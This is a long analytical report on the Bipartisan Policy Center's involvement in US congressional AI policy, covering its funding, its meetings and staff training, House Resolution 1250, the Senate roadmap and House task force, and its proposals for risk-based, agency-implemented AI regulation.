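# The Bipartisan Policy Center's Positions on AI Legislation in Congress

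## BPC and the two congressional AI reports

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that brings Republicans and Democrats together to work out policy both parties can vote for. It works mostly on the federal budget, energy, housing, health and the workforce, but it has also taken part in the debate over how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators published a roadmap for AI policy, and a bipartisan House task force published a much longer report that December. Both documents were advice to the rest of Congress about what to legislate, and BPC responded to both.

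### BPC and BPC Action

Four former Senate majority leaders founded BPC in 2007: the Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole and the Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell. On its page *Democracy depends on bipartisanship*, BPC describes its method as "finding ways to marry policy ideas and political principles from both sides".

BPC is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities and educational bodies. Under the rules of the IRS, the federal tax agency, it may do some lobbying, but attempts to influence legislation may not form a substantial part of its work. Urging members of Congress or their staff to support or oppose a bill counts towards this limit. Holding educational meetings does not count, and neither does pressing an executive agency about its regulations, because the IRS does not treat an agency's actions as legislation.

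BPC Action is a separate organisation without that limit. InfluenceWatch's *Bipartisan Policy Center Action*, an entry in a directory of advocacy groups, describes it as BPC's 501(c)(4) affiliate. The IRS lets a 501(c)(4) group lobby as its sole or primary activity, and BPC Action says it "engages in aggressive advocacy". BPC put it more bluntly in its 2011 annual report, quoted in DeSmog's *Bipartisan Policy Center*, saying that BPC "impacts the public dialogue", after which its advocacy arm, at that time the BPC Advocacy Network, "influences the policy outcomes".

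The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how BPC and BPC Action worked on an energy bill. In January 2024 BPC published a paper on permitting reform, meaning faster approval of energy projects. Senators put several of the paper's options into the Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024. BPC Action then pushed for the bill, and the Senate energy committee approved it by 15 votes to 4. The order of events is clear enough, but BPC's account of its own influence deserves some caution.

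"BPC backed the bill" can mean several things. BPC may have published an idea that a senator's staff later wrote into a draft. Its experts may have answered a congressional office's technical questions, which implies no view of the bill. BPC received more than 260 requests for such help, according to the annual report. Or BPC Action may have asked members to vote yes, which is an endorsement. BPC can also endorse bills, within the IRS limit, so it matters which of the two organizations issued a statement. Because BPC has a legal reason to limit its endorsements, its silence about a bill is weak evidence that it disliked the bill.

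Publicity from BPC and BPC Action makes it harder to tell the two organisations apart. They have different presidents, Margaret Spellings at BPC and Michele Stockwell at BPC Action, and different boards, though at least two people sat on both in 2024. But they publish a single annual report, which doesn't separate the two organisations' work in its headline tallies, such as the 78 bills that got through a committee or a chamber.

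The Bipartisan Policy Center's donors include technology companies with a stake in AI law. For 2024, BPC listed Google as giving $1 million or more, Amazon $500,000 to $1 million, NVIDIA $50,000 to $100,000, and OpenAI $10,000 to $25,000. BPC's unaudited revenue that year totalled $35.7 million. The donor list does not show which programmes the money paid for, so we cannot tell from it whether any gift affected BPC's work on AI.

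### Comprehensive, sectoral and use-case-specific rules

A comprehensive AI law is one statute that sets rules for AI across the whole economy, such as the European Union's AI Act. Sectoral regulation leaves each field to the agency already responsible for it, under that field's own laws. Use-case-specific rules vary in strictness depending on what people use an AI system for and how much harm that use could do.

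Suppose a bank uses one AI system to score loan applications and a chatbot to tell customers when the branch is open. A comprehensive law would cover both systems under the same AI statute as a hospital's scan reader and a school's essay marker. Sectoral regulation would not require an AI statute. Banking regulators would apply lending law to the loan scorer, including the existing duty to tell rejected applicants why, and the Food and Drug Administration would handle the scan reader. Use-case-specific rules might require the bank to test the loan scorer for bias and explain its results, but require almost nothing for the chatbot, even if the same model runs both.

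These categories overlap. "Comprehensive" and "sectoral" describe how many statutes there are and who enforces them, while "use-case-specific" describes what triggers a rule. The EU's AI Act is comprehensive but also sorts systems by use, and it lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. A sectoral regulator can also sort systems by use. Someone who calls for rules based on risk and use could therefore favor either one comprehensive law or a sectoral approach.

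### The Senate: from framework to roadmap

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then the Senate majority leader, set out his SAFE Innovation framework in June 2023 as a short statement of aims with no bill attached. In the text that Senate Democrats published, SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and "explain", with innovation as a fifth objective. Security covered jobs as well as national defence, and accountability covered misinformation, bias, copyright and liability. "Foundations" meant that AI systems should fit democratic values, and "explain" meant working out what the government and the public need to know about a system. Schumer wanted Senate committees to write bipartisan bills while a small group of senators from both parties developed the wider response.

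That group became the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. It arranged three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified, and then nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, held on six days.

| Date in 2023 | Forum topics |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum |
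| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI |
| 1 November | AI and the workforce; high-impact uses of AI |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy; privacy and liability |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks; national security |

The four senators moderated the forums and wanted the experts to argue with one another, whereas witnesses at an ordinary committee hearing answer senators' questions in public. More than 150 experts took part. The first forum brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the heads of the AFL-CIO union federation and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Later forums included more academics, smaller companies and advocacy groups. The attendance lists show no one as representing BPC.

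According to the senators, participants agreed most easily on general points and on funding. Everyone at the first forum accepted that government had an important role. Everyone at the second wanted federal spending on AI research to at least match the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress. The commission had recommended $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. Participants disagreed about how to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Some wanted to use technical measures such as the amount of computation, while others wanted to go by how a system is used.

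The working group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Closely following the second forum, the roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI "as soon as possible", with emergency funding to close the gap in the meantime. By comparison, the House task force later put federal spending on AI research and development in 2023 at $2.9 billion.

The senators asked colleagues to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would authorise the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. They were much less specific about regulation. Their usual wording, "encourages the relevant committees" to consider or explore something, leaves each committee to decide whether to write a bill and what to put in it. They took this approach because no single committee has jurisdiction over AI and they meant to complement the committee system rather than replace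 it.

The senators started from existing law. They wrote that consumer protection and civil rights statutes should apply to AI systems, and that committees should look for gaps within their own fields. Where a committee found a gap, Congress could if necessary place "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI", such as testing or transparency. This combines the sectoral and use-case-specific approaches. But in the chapter on risk, the senators favoured a system based on what an AI model is capable of, whatever its owner uses it for. They asked committees to work out when a model should need evaluation before release. The roadmap therefore supports several theories of regulation without committing the Senate to one.

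The senators' report supports "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" but does not propose a comprehensive AI law. A comprehensive privacy law would cover data security, consent, consumers' rights over their data and the companies that trade in it. It would apply to AI developers in the same way as to other businesses that collect personal data, such as supermarkets with loyalty cards.

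### The House task force

The House started later and used a more conventional format. In February 2024 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a Bipartisan Task Force on AI and each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The members came from the committees that would handle any AI bills, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Jeffries's office. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, completing its work.

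Published accounts disagree about the report's length and number of recommendations. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 273 pages and 85 recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives 253 pages and quotes the task force's own tally of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The task force's tally is the one to use. The 20-page difference probably arises because only one of the page counts includes the front matter.

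The task force worked from seven principles. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic computer science, lists them in full in *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*. Several are hard to object to, such as promoting innovation and keeping humans at the centre. Two directly concern the form a law should take.

One principle is to "affirm the use of a sectoral regulatory structure". The reasoning is that medical regulators already understand medicine and banking regulators lending, so they are better placed than a new AI agency to judge what AI does in their fields. This works only if those regulators also understand AI, so the task force, in its chapter on civil rights, asked Congress to make sure that sectoral regulators have the expertise and resources they need. It made a similar point about financial regulators.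 Under a related principle, identifying "AI issue novelty", lawmakers should check whether a problem is new because of AI or is an old one that current law already covers.

The other is to "take an incremental approach" by passing narrower measures as problems become clear and revisiting them as the technology changes. When the report came out, Lieu explained the members' caution by saying "we don't know what we don't know". The task force called the report "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress".

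An incremental approach can also mean putting off hard decisions, and the task force does this in some chapters. Kudrin and colleagues describe how it handled preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Its members set out several options, including a uniform national rule, a temporary ban on state action, and federal minimum standards that states could exceed, and then recommended a study. The task force found no case for restricting open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, but left room to do so later. On privacy, it wanted laws that are "generally applicable and technology-neutral", a shorter version of what the senators had requested. It supported university research without naming a sum, which CRA contrasted with the Senate's $32 billion.

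The two documents are nonetheless close on the main point. Both groups began with existing law and existing committees or agencies, and neither asked for a single AI statute. The House members made sectoral regulation an explicit principle, while the senators reached a similar position by assigning the work to committees.

Congress has moved slowly since. In 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers' interests, complained that the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive AI legislation nearly two years after the roadmap. In the House, Obernolte went well beyond the task force's call for a study. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would preempt state AI laws for three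 years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia traced to the larger draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the developers of the most advanced models, with duties that grow with company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those duties attach to the developer and the model rather than to a sector or use case, so the bill is closer to the capability-based system in the senators' chapter on risk. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), but by 17 September none had reached the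 House floor.

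## Meetings and training for Congress

BPC began working on AI in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and it started by holding meetings. Its record of these meetings shows who had access to whom, which subjects came up and where the participants agreed. It is harder to establish whether a meeting changed a bill. That requires other evidence, such as matching text or a sponsor's statement, and BPC's first AI project is the only one here with both.

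### The Hurd–Kelly project

BPC's partners were Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, who had been the chair and senior minority member of a House subcommittee on information technology. In 2018 they published a paper on AI policy and held what Kelly, in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), called the first congressional hearing on AI. Kelly thought the country was "woefully underprepared for this technological revolution", according to *Reps. Kelly & Hurd Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center*, a news item from the engineers' society ASME. The Obama and Trump administrations had both issued AI plans, and Hurd and Kelly wanted Congress to issue one too.

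BPC held about half a dozen roundtables and heard from more than 80 organisations and individuals, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Jason Grumet, then BPC's president, gave those figures at BPC's online event *An AI National Strategy for Congress* in August 2020, according to the transcript. BPC then published four white papers, on the workforce, national security, research and development, and ethics. It partnered with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on the security paper and with the Center for a New American Security on the research paper.

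Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opened the August event as chair of the National Security Commission on AI. He said the commission's recommendations were very similar to BPC's, and attributed this to "common wisdom or common delusion". But he pointed out that two of his commissioners were associated with BPC's two partner institutes. Because some of the same people were advising both bodies, their agreement counts for less than it would between two separate groups.

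### House Resolution 1250

Hurd said at the event that he wanted a resolution rather than a bill because a bill would have to get through all the many committees with a claim on AI. A resolution, he said, could set a broad direction, and later Congresses could turn individual recommendations into bills. He then invited congressional staff who were watching to sign up their bosses as co-sponsors. BPC's tax status limits this kind of recruiting, and Grumet stepped in to say, "We are a 501 C3 organization, but I thank you for that opportunity."

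Hurd and Kelly introduced the first version in September 2020 as a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must approve. It died after referral to six House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HCR116* (2020). They tried again with a simple resolution, which needs only the House's approval. On 8 December, Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to release it from the same six committees and consider it immediately, and the Congressional Record shows no objection. News reports accurately called the adoption unanimous, but this means only that nobody present objected, not that most members had studied the text.

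The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020) has five principles to guide a national AI strategy:

- global leadership
- a prepared workforce
- national security
- effective research and development
- ethics, reduced bias, fairness, and privacy

The last four correspond to the four white papers. The match is easiest to check for ethics because the Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and Ethics* has its own five key principles.

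| BPC's ethics paper | House Resolution 1250 |
|---|---|
| Fund research on bias, fairness and privacy | Agencies should support this research |
| Encourage diversity among AI workers | A finding that diversity helps to reduce bias, and support for including under-represented students |
| Encourage voluntary standards on fairness and bias | Agencies should help develop voluntary standards |
| Build on existing regulation where possible, and tailor rules to use cases according to risk | Findings that oversight should start from existing frameworks and consider risk; committees should look for gaps in current law |
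| Keep AI and privacy distinct, but let AI inform privacy law | Committees should advance federal privacy reforms |

The two texts use almost identical wording on voluntary standards, including the phrase "shared conceptual foundations, terminology, and best practices". The fourth row matters most for the form of AI law, and there the resolution weakened BPC's position. BPC wanted regulation "tailored to different use cases using a risk-based approach". Hurd and Kelly put the point about risk in the resolution's findings, which are background statements, rather than among the actions the House wanted taken. The action they kept was for each committee to review existing law.

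BPC's wording on privacy also became vaguer. It had recommended that Congress enact federal data privacy legislation, according to *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, but its later phrase, "privacy reforms", could mean much less.

The resolution also resembles parts of the other papers. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET, warned that competition with China and Russia could push governments to deploy untested systems, leading to accidents and unintended escalation. The resolution calls for security agencies to prioritise AI for non-critical tasks until systems are reliable enough for critical ones, and for the United States to set up crisis communications with both countries. It also includes a finding on algorithms that need less data, a subject Hurd had said the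 papers covered.

BPC's own documents differ on how much of the resolution came from BPC. *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership*, a BPC press release by Donnellan, quotes Grumet as counting 50 recommendations and 20 principles from the four papers. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023), written for a Commerce Department agency, mentions only "several recommendations". Nyczepir's *Hurd and Kelly's national AI strategy resolution passes House* reported 78 actions, all based on the white papers. The adopted text has roughly 50 items that express what the House wants done, so the 78 probably include some findings.

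Kelly told the House that the resolution was the culmination of more than a year's work with BPC. That statement, together with the match between the resolution's text and BPC's papers, is unusually strong evidence of a think tank's influence. But the ideas may not have originated with BPC. Kelly also traced the resolution to the 2018 hearings, and BPC thanked both sponsors for their guidance "throughout the entire drafting process", so the sponsors had helped shape the papers they later drew on.

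The resolution had no legal force, provided no money and placed no duty on any agency. The House had adopted principles for a strategy that had yet to be written. The Bipartisan Policy Center later told federal officials in its *AI RMF RFI Comments* that it had "played a central role in developing a national strategy" for Congress, and mislabelled the measure as a concurrent resolution. Hurd hoped the resolution would give the next couple of Congresses a framework for debating the specifics, according to the Office of Rep. Robin Kelly's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020). He left the House a few weeks after it passed.

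CSET's *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals* covers the resolution and a separate bill, by then on President Trump's desk, that authorised billions of dollars for AI research. Other items stalled, including a national computing and data resource for researchers. The House said in 2020 that Congress should consider one, and in May 2024 the four senators behind the roadmap were still asking colleagues to authorise it. The senators also told committees to look for gaps in existing law, much as Hurd and Kelly had, but nothing in the roadmap ties this to BPC.

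### The impact-assessment meetings

The experts in 2020 disagreed more about impact assessments than about any other subject. An impact assessment is a documented review of the harms and benefits that an AI system may bring, and the participants could not agree on what one should look like or how precisely it should deal with bias. BPC spent about a year on the problem and by 2022 had held four meetings with people from industry, academia, government and civil society. It reported the results in *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments*.

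The first of the six shared goals was to look beyond "hard law", meaning binding statutes and regulations. Participants were wary of the EU's proposed AI Act, which BPC said could force companies to hand their source code to regulators. They preferred the approach of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, which was piloting a voluntary framework for managing AI risk before anyone considered what binding rules might look like. Participants did not reject binding rules, but they wanted experience with a voluntary version first.

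Two of the goals were that companies should treat an assessment as a continuing process, because AI systems change after release, and that they should begin at "step zero", with the training data. If a bank is accused of giving a husband a higher credit limit than his wife, for example, a continuous record of its decisions would be much more useful than a form filled in once before launch, because the bank could trace which decision or input went wrong.

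Participants also wanted companies to test for more than accuracy. BPC gave the example of a health company that uses past spending as a stand-in for medical need when identifying patients at high risk of emergency room visits. The system may predict spending well but still overlook people of colour, who may spend less on care than their condition warrants. Spotting this problem takes more than programming skill. Another goal was to teach AI in subjects such as philosophy and sociology as well as computer science.

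The remaining goal was to tailor assessments to each industry or agency, with some common core requirements, instead of using a single general framework. Participants wanted this because a film recommender and a national security system can do very different kinds of harm. This approach is close to sectoral regulation, but only for assessments.

The groups differed in what they emphasised.

| Group | Main concerns |
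|---|---|
| Industry | Working through auditing and certification before any binding rules; recognising that different ethical frameworks lead to different conclusions |
| Academia | More investment in academic research, since computing power and data had become concentrated in private companies; safeguards for civil and human rights |
| Government | A voluntary US approach distinct from the EU's; prizes and shared expertise to encourage responsible development |
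| Civil society | Guidance and education; risk frameworks from international standards bodies; assessments that help people inside an organisation catch problems without inviting backlash or extra liability |

BPC listed open questions as well as goals. Participants did not settle which applications count as high-risk, who should decide, or whether to group risks by industry or by use case. The last question is a narrower version of the choice between sectoral and use-case-specific rules. Because BPC chose the participants, wrote the summary, and published no vote counts, the six goals are good evidence of what BPC heard and thought worth passing on, but weaker evidence of a consensus among AI experts generally. BPC later used the conclusions in its advice to federal agencies.

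### AI 101

In 2024 BPC moved from consulting experts to teaching congressional staff. Its AI 101 programme combined workshops for House and Senate staff with a website of on-demand sessions and reading. According to BPC's launch announcement, staff would learn the history of AI, its common terms, and how AI, machine learning and big data differ. Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions advised on the curriculum.

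Tom Romanoff, who ran BPC's technology programme, told The Hill that the workshops were intended for people who did not necessarily work on AI legislation (*Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed 'AI 101' for Congress*). Aides who handle subjects such as farm policy or veterans' health will eventually encounter AI too, and may have nobody in the office to ask about it. BPC planned the workshops in four parts, or "pillars". The first covered fundamentals, and BPC would use questions and feedback from it to choose the focus of later sessions. Romanoff also hoped to try some workshops at state level.

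BPC said in late 2025 that it had briefed hundreds of staffers. BPC's own figure is little evidence of what those staffers learned or whether any of them worked on an AI bill. Given its audience, the course was an unlikely way to promote a particular bill. It more probably influenced the vocabulary staff use and their relationships with BPC, since staff who first learned about AI from BPC know whom to call when a bill reaches them.

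### The AI Insight Forums

BPC had no visible part in Schumer's forums, and it is not on the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's attendance lists. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which covers the second to ninth forums, also omits BPC, though its lists differ from the senators' in a few names, such as who represented the service employees' union. The senators did invite other think tanks, including Brookings, the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress.

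At least three people who had advised on BPC's 2020 papers attended the forums, each representing another organisation: Austin Carson, Lisa Rice and Nicol Turner Lee. No known BPC event or article was devoted to the forums. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Presentation to Research America on AI* (2023), a set of slides for an outside audience, lists them in a single line as "ongoing". BPC staff may have spoken privately with the senators' aides, but there is no public evidence of it, and the forums are no reason to give BPC credit for the roadmap.

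### Funding and independence

Google was the lead financial sponsor of AI 101. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, sat on BPC's President's Council and had represented Google at the first Insight Forum. Google was therefore paying to teach AI to people who help write laws in which it had a great deal at stake. Romanoff responded in The Hill that Google had played no role in crafting the curriculum and that BPC maintained "fierce independence" from its funders in editorial matters.

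That answers the most direct worry, that Google wrote the lessons. But a sponsor can also have an effect by choosing what to fund. Walker explained Google's interest in this project by saying that "we all need to make it easier to learn about and use AI tools". A course in fundamentals suits that aim better than, for example, a course on suing AI companies would. This doesn't make the teaching wrong, and a fair test would be to compare the workshop materials with those of a course without industry funding.

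Funders were more closely involved in the white papers. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* lists nine: Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. Seven of them, all but KPMG and Cotiviti, also had employees who informed the papers or commented on them. The chief executive of Cotiviti, a health data company, had been a panellist at BPC's AI event in October 2019, according to *Bipartisan Policy Center Event on the Future of AI* (2019), notes published by SIFMA, a financial trade group.

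BPC also consulted critics of the industry, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the AI Now Institute, though it noted that being listed did not mean they endorsed the papers. BPC and outside advocates clearly disagreed about standards. BPC wanted NIST to develop voluntary ones, while EPIC wanted a mandatory baseline. BPC's position was easier for its funders to accept, but government officials at the impact-assessment meetings, who had no AI products to sell, also favoured a voluntary approach.

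## BPC's written recommendations on the form of AI law

BPC wanted an approach between sectoral regulation and a comprehensive AI law. Congress would write broad protections into statute, federal agencies would fill in the details, and how strict the rules were would depend on how people used a system. BPC described this approach most fully in *AI Accountability Policy RFC*, a letter dated 12 June 2023, eleven months before the Senate roadmap. It sent the letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that was asking how to hold AI developers and users to account.

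### From existing rules to new law

In 2020 BPC asked regulators to build on existing rules where possible and adjust them to the risk of each use. It came closest to a purely sectoral position in 2021, in *Advancing AI*, a short post for the new administration and Congress. BPC wrote that each federal agency should work out what risks, "if any", AI posed in its own field, then apply or modernise its regulations. It also wrote that Congress and the administration should place guardrails around AI "if appropriate", which left open whether any new statute was necessary.

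BPC also sent NIST three letters in 2021 and 2022 about the voluntary risk framework the agency was drafting. A company using the framework decides who is responsible for its AI systems, works out where they could do harm, tests for those harms and acts on the results.

The Bipartisan Policy Center argued in the first letter that judging such risks takes deep knowledge of each sector. Its example was a system that looks for cancer in MRI scans. A false alarm leads to unnecessary and costly procedures, while a missed cancer delays treatment, and a single accuracy score does not show the trade-off between the two errors. BPC wanted NIST to analyse the effects of each kind of error and to advise on measures of fairness for different uses. It also thought state agencies should adopt the federal standards.

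In April 2022, the Bipartisan Policy Center (2022) told NIST that existing sectoral regulation in housing, insurance and employment "may not provide the oversight necessary" to protect people from AI's risks. BPC also had doubts about NIST's draft framework, which gave companies no criteria for deciding when a risk was too great. It contrasted this with the EU's proposed AI Act, which defined risks strictly and banned some systems, but declined to endorse either approach.

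Because the framework was voluntary, BPC added, companies "may need more substantial incentives" to adopt it. BPC's 2023 letter quoted this remark without the "may". BPC went further in September 2022, in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (2022). It wanted NIST to add specific questions from existing impact assessments to the framework and to define who was responsible when a system did harm. It also said developers should know that "there will be consequences" if they fell short. NIST does not punish companies, so the consequences would have to come from a regulator or a court.

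### The 2023 scheme

Experts at BPC's 2022 meetings had generally wanted to try a voluntary framework first. But by the time BPC wrote to NTIA, generative AI had spread widely, and BPC reported that experts from several sectors wanted legislation "sooner rather than later".

States and cities were also writing their own rules. New York City required bias audits of certain hiring tools, Illinois regulated the use of AI on video interviews, and Colorado restricted algorithms in insurance. No federal AI law explicitly required developers or users to carry out audits or impact assessments. BPC warned that differing local laws could confuse companies and make it harder for authorities to work together on enforcement.

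Under BPC's proposal, Congress would first put "broad requirements" to protect civil rights and fundamental American values into "one or more AI governance laws". These could clarify how existing laws apply to AI, close gaps in them, or both. The Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and two other federal bodies had already said that their existing authority covered automated systems. A company might dispute that, so Congress could confirm it in statute.

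The laws would then direct the relevant agencies to write regulations explaining what the requirements mean in practice. This keeps the main advantage of sectoral regulation, which is that regulators know their own fields. Congress would tell the agencies to act, whereas BPC's 2021 position left each agency to decide whether AI called for new rules.

Companies could follow international standards or widely trusted frameworks to help "achieve and demonstrate compliance". BPC did not propose a safe harbour, under which a company that followed a standard would automatically satisfy the law. Still, if regulators gave some credit for using NIST's framework, companies would have one of the incentives that BPC had found missing in 2022, although BPC did not make this connection.

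The last element is a mix of hard law and soft law, such as voluntary standards and guidance. BPC thought the right balance would depend on the use, with stricter requirements for riskier uses.

The phrase "one or more" is the closest BPC came to saying whether AI law should be comprehensive or sectoral. A single statute containing those requirements would be a comprehensive AI law, though probably a much shorter one than the EU's. Separate statutes for hiring, lending and medicine would be closer to sectoral regulation. BPC's wording allows for both, so it is wrong to cite the letter as a call for one big AI law or as a defence of leaving everything to existing statutes.

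### High-risk, high-reward uses

BPC had set out its view of risk earlier in 2023, in *Defining High-Risk, High-Reward AI*. Uses of AI can pose high risks when they affect physical safety, national or economic security, or people's access to jobs, housing, health care, education, finance and government services, but several of these uses can also do a great deal of good.

BPC wanted tougher rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not rules that would prohibit the high-reward ones. It worried that a regulator looking only at the dangers might set requirements so strict that nobody could use the system, and the public would lose its benefits. It also worried that heavy requirements could prevent researchers from developing valuable new uses.

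BPC suggested looking at both the system and its setting, since some systems harm people even when they work as intended. Looking at the system means examining its training data, its accuracy and how well anyone can explain its results. The setting includes the system's purpose, the amount of human oversight, the number of people affected and what happens if the system fails.

BPC left open whether to judge an AI system on its own or against whatever it would replace. The choice can reverse the conclusion, since a program that makes some biased lending decisions looks bad on its own but may look good compared with a loan officer who makes more of them.

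The draft EU law dealt with rewards less directly. It banned systems that posed an "unacceptable risk", which implied that their risks far outweighed their benefits. BPC observed that, for other high-risk systems, the market would apparently decide whether the rewards justified the cost of compliance. BPC wanted policymakers to weigh the rewards when they set the requirements. Its warning against prohibition covers only high-reward uses, so it does not rule out banning a dangerous system that does little good.

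Risks and rewards often fall on different people. The Bipartisan Policy Center told NIST in 2022 that decision-makers inside an organisation may weigh risks differently from the outsiders who experience them. Its 2023 documents do not explain how to weigh a company's savings against the harm to someone it wrongly turns away.

### An illustration: software that screens job applicants

This example does not come from BPC. Suppose a company sells software that scores CVs and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. One employer that buys it notices that hardly any applicants over 50 get through.

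Under purely sectoral regulation, employment regulators would apply existing age discrimination law to the employer. They could publish guidance on testing software that scores applicants if they thought the problem deserved attention. But without a duty to test, the case might depend on a complaint, and rejected applicants may not know that software scored them. The company that built the software might have few duties.

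Under BPC's scheme, Congress might first require that automated hiring systems respect civil rights and that somebody be accountable for their decisions. It would then direct employment regulators to write detailed rules. Since BPC counts access to employment among the high-risk areas, those regulators could require bias tests before launch and regularly afterwards, and specify whether the vendor or the employer must run them. The vendor could offer its records from NIST's framework as evidence of compliance. A program that only scheduled interviews might face nothing stricter than voluntary guidance. If regulators agreed that screening software was high-reward, they would also have to avoid making the tests so expensive that nobody could use the software.

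The obvious model for a comprehensive law is the EU's AI Act, which RAND's *Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2024) describes as the first detailed framework of its kind. Under a similar law, legislators themselves would name hiring as a high-risk use and set duties for all such uses, perhaps including documentation and human oversight. The vendor could find most of its obligations in one place, but employment regulators would have less freedom to adapt them.

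Colorado adopted a similar approach in May 2024. Its AI law requires risk assessments and transparency for high-risk applications in areas such as employment, health care and housing, according to *AI Regulation and Federalism*, from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center.

The vendor might run much the same bias test under BPC's scheme as under a European-style comprehensive law. Under the comprehensive law, the legislature largely decides in advance whether the test is necessary, while BPC would have Congress set the aim and leave more of the detail to agencies.

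### The missing list of high-risk uses

The scheme's weakest point is that the rules become stricter as the risk rises, but BPC did not say which uses belong in the strictest group. It named areas such as employment, but these are too broad to serve as categories. Employment, for example, includes both software that scores CVs and software that schedules interviews. Without a list, a senator and a software company could both endorse BPC's principle and still disagree about which systems should face the strictest rules.

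The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) acknowledged that it was "an open question" in the United States which uses of AI are both high-risk and high-reward, and proposed that policymakers and other interested groups build a consensus on the answer. This is a sensible way to write a list of such uses, but it is slow, and BPC's 2022 meetings had already ended without agreement. Companies that expect to be placed in the strictest group also have good reason to prolong the discussion.

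Delay favours soft law, because until there is agreement on binding rules, there is only voluntary guidance. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has objected to this: "Soft law was never meant to be a permanent solution." BPC's best reply is that its scheme doesn't rely on soft law alone. Congress could enact the broad protections first, and these would bind companies while agencies worked on the details, but this answers the objection only if Congress passes the law.

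The technology policy group SCSP, which supports sectoral regulation, argues that giving a central regulator oversight of AI across many uses would cause inefficiencies, and that the country should modernise its existing regulators instead. This objection applies less to BPC's proposal, which would leave the detailed rules to the relevant agencies. But those agencies would need to interpret the same broad requirements consistently, or they could create a federal version of the patchwork BPC complained about in the states.

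### The case for a privacy law

BPC was less tentative about privacy. It had called for federal privacy legislation in 2020, and in the NTIA letter it asked for a federal consumer data privacy law, which the senators later also supported in their roadmap. BPC argued that such a law would help ensure AI developers obtained their training and testing data properly. The law could also govern which personal data a system processes once in use, and how.

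BPC attached the condition that limits on data processing should not stop developers from using data they need to reduce bias. In the hiring illustration, the vendor cannot easily tell whether its software rejects too many older applicants unless it knows how old they are. A privacy law that simply required companies to collect as little personal data as possible could make that test harder. BPC did not draft an exception. A broad one could let a company collect sensitive data in the name of fairness and then use it for something else.

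BPC also urged Congress to consider privacy, AI governance and online content moderation together, so that new laws on them would not conflict. A social media site's recommendation algorithm, for example, could fall under all three.

### State laws and the 2025 moratorium

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked for advice on a new AI Action Plan. It wanted priority actions that would sustain American "AI dominance" and avoid unnecessary burdens on private companies. The government published 10,068 responses, according to *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. BPC submitted recommendations and later published a series of articles on the finished plan. Because the request concerned executive branch priorities, BPC's participation is weaker evidence of its view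 on AI statutes than the 2023 letter is.

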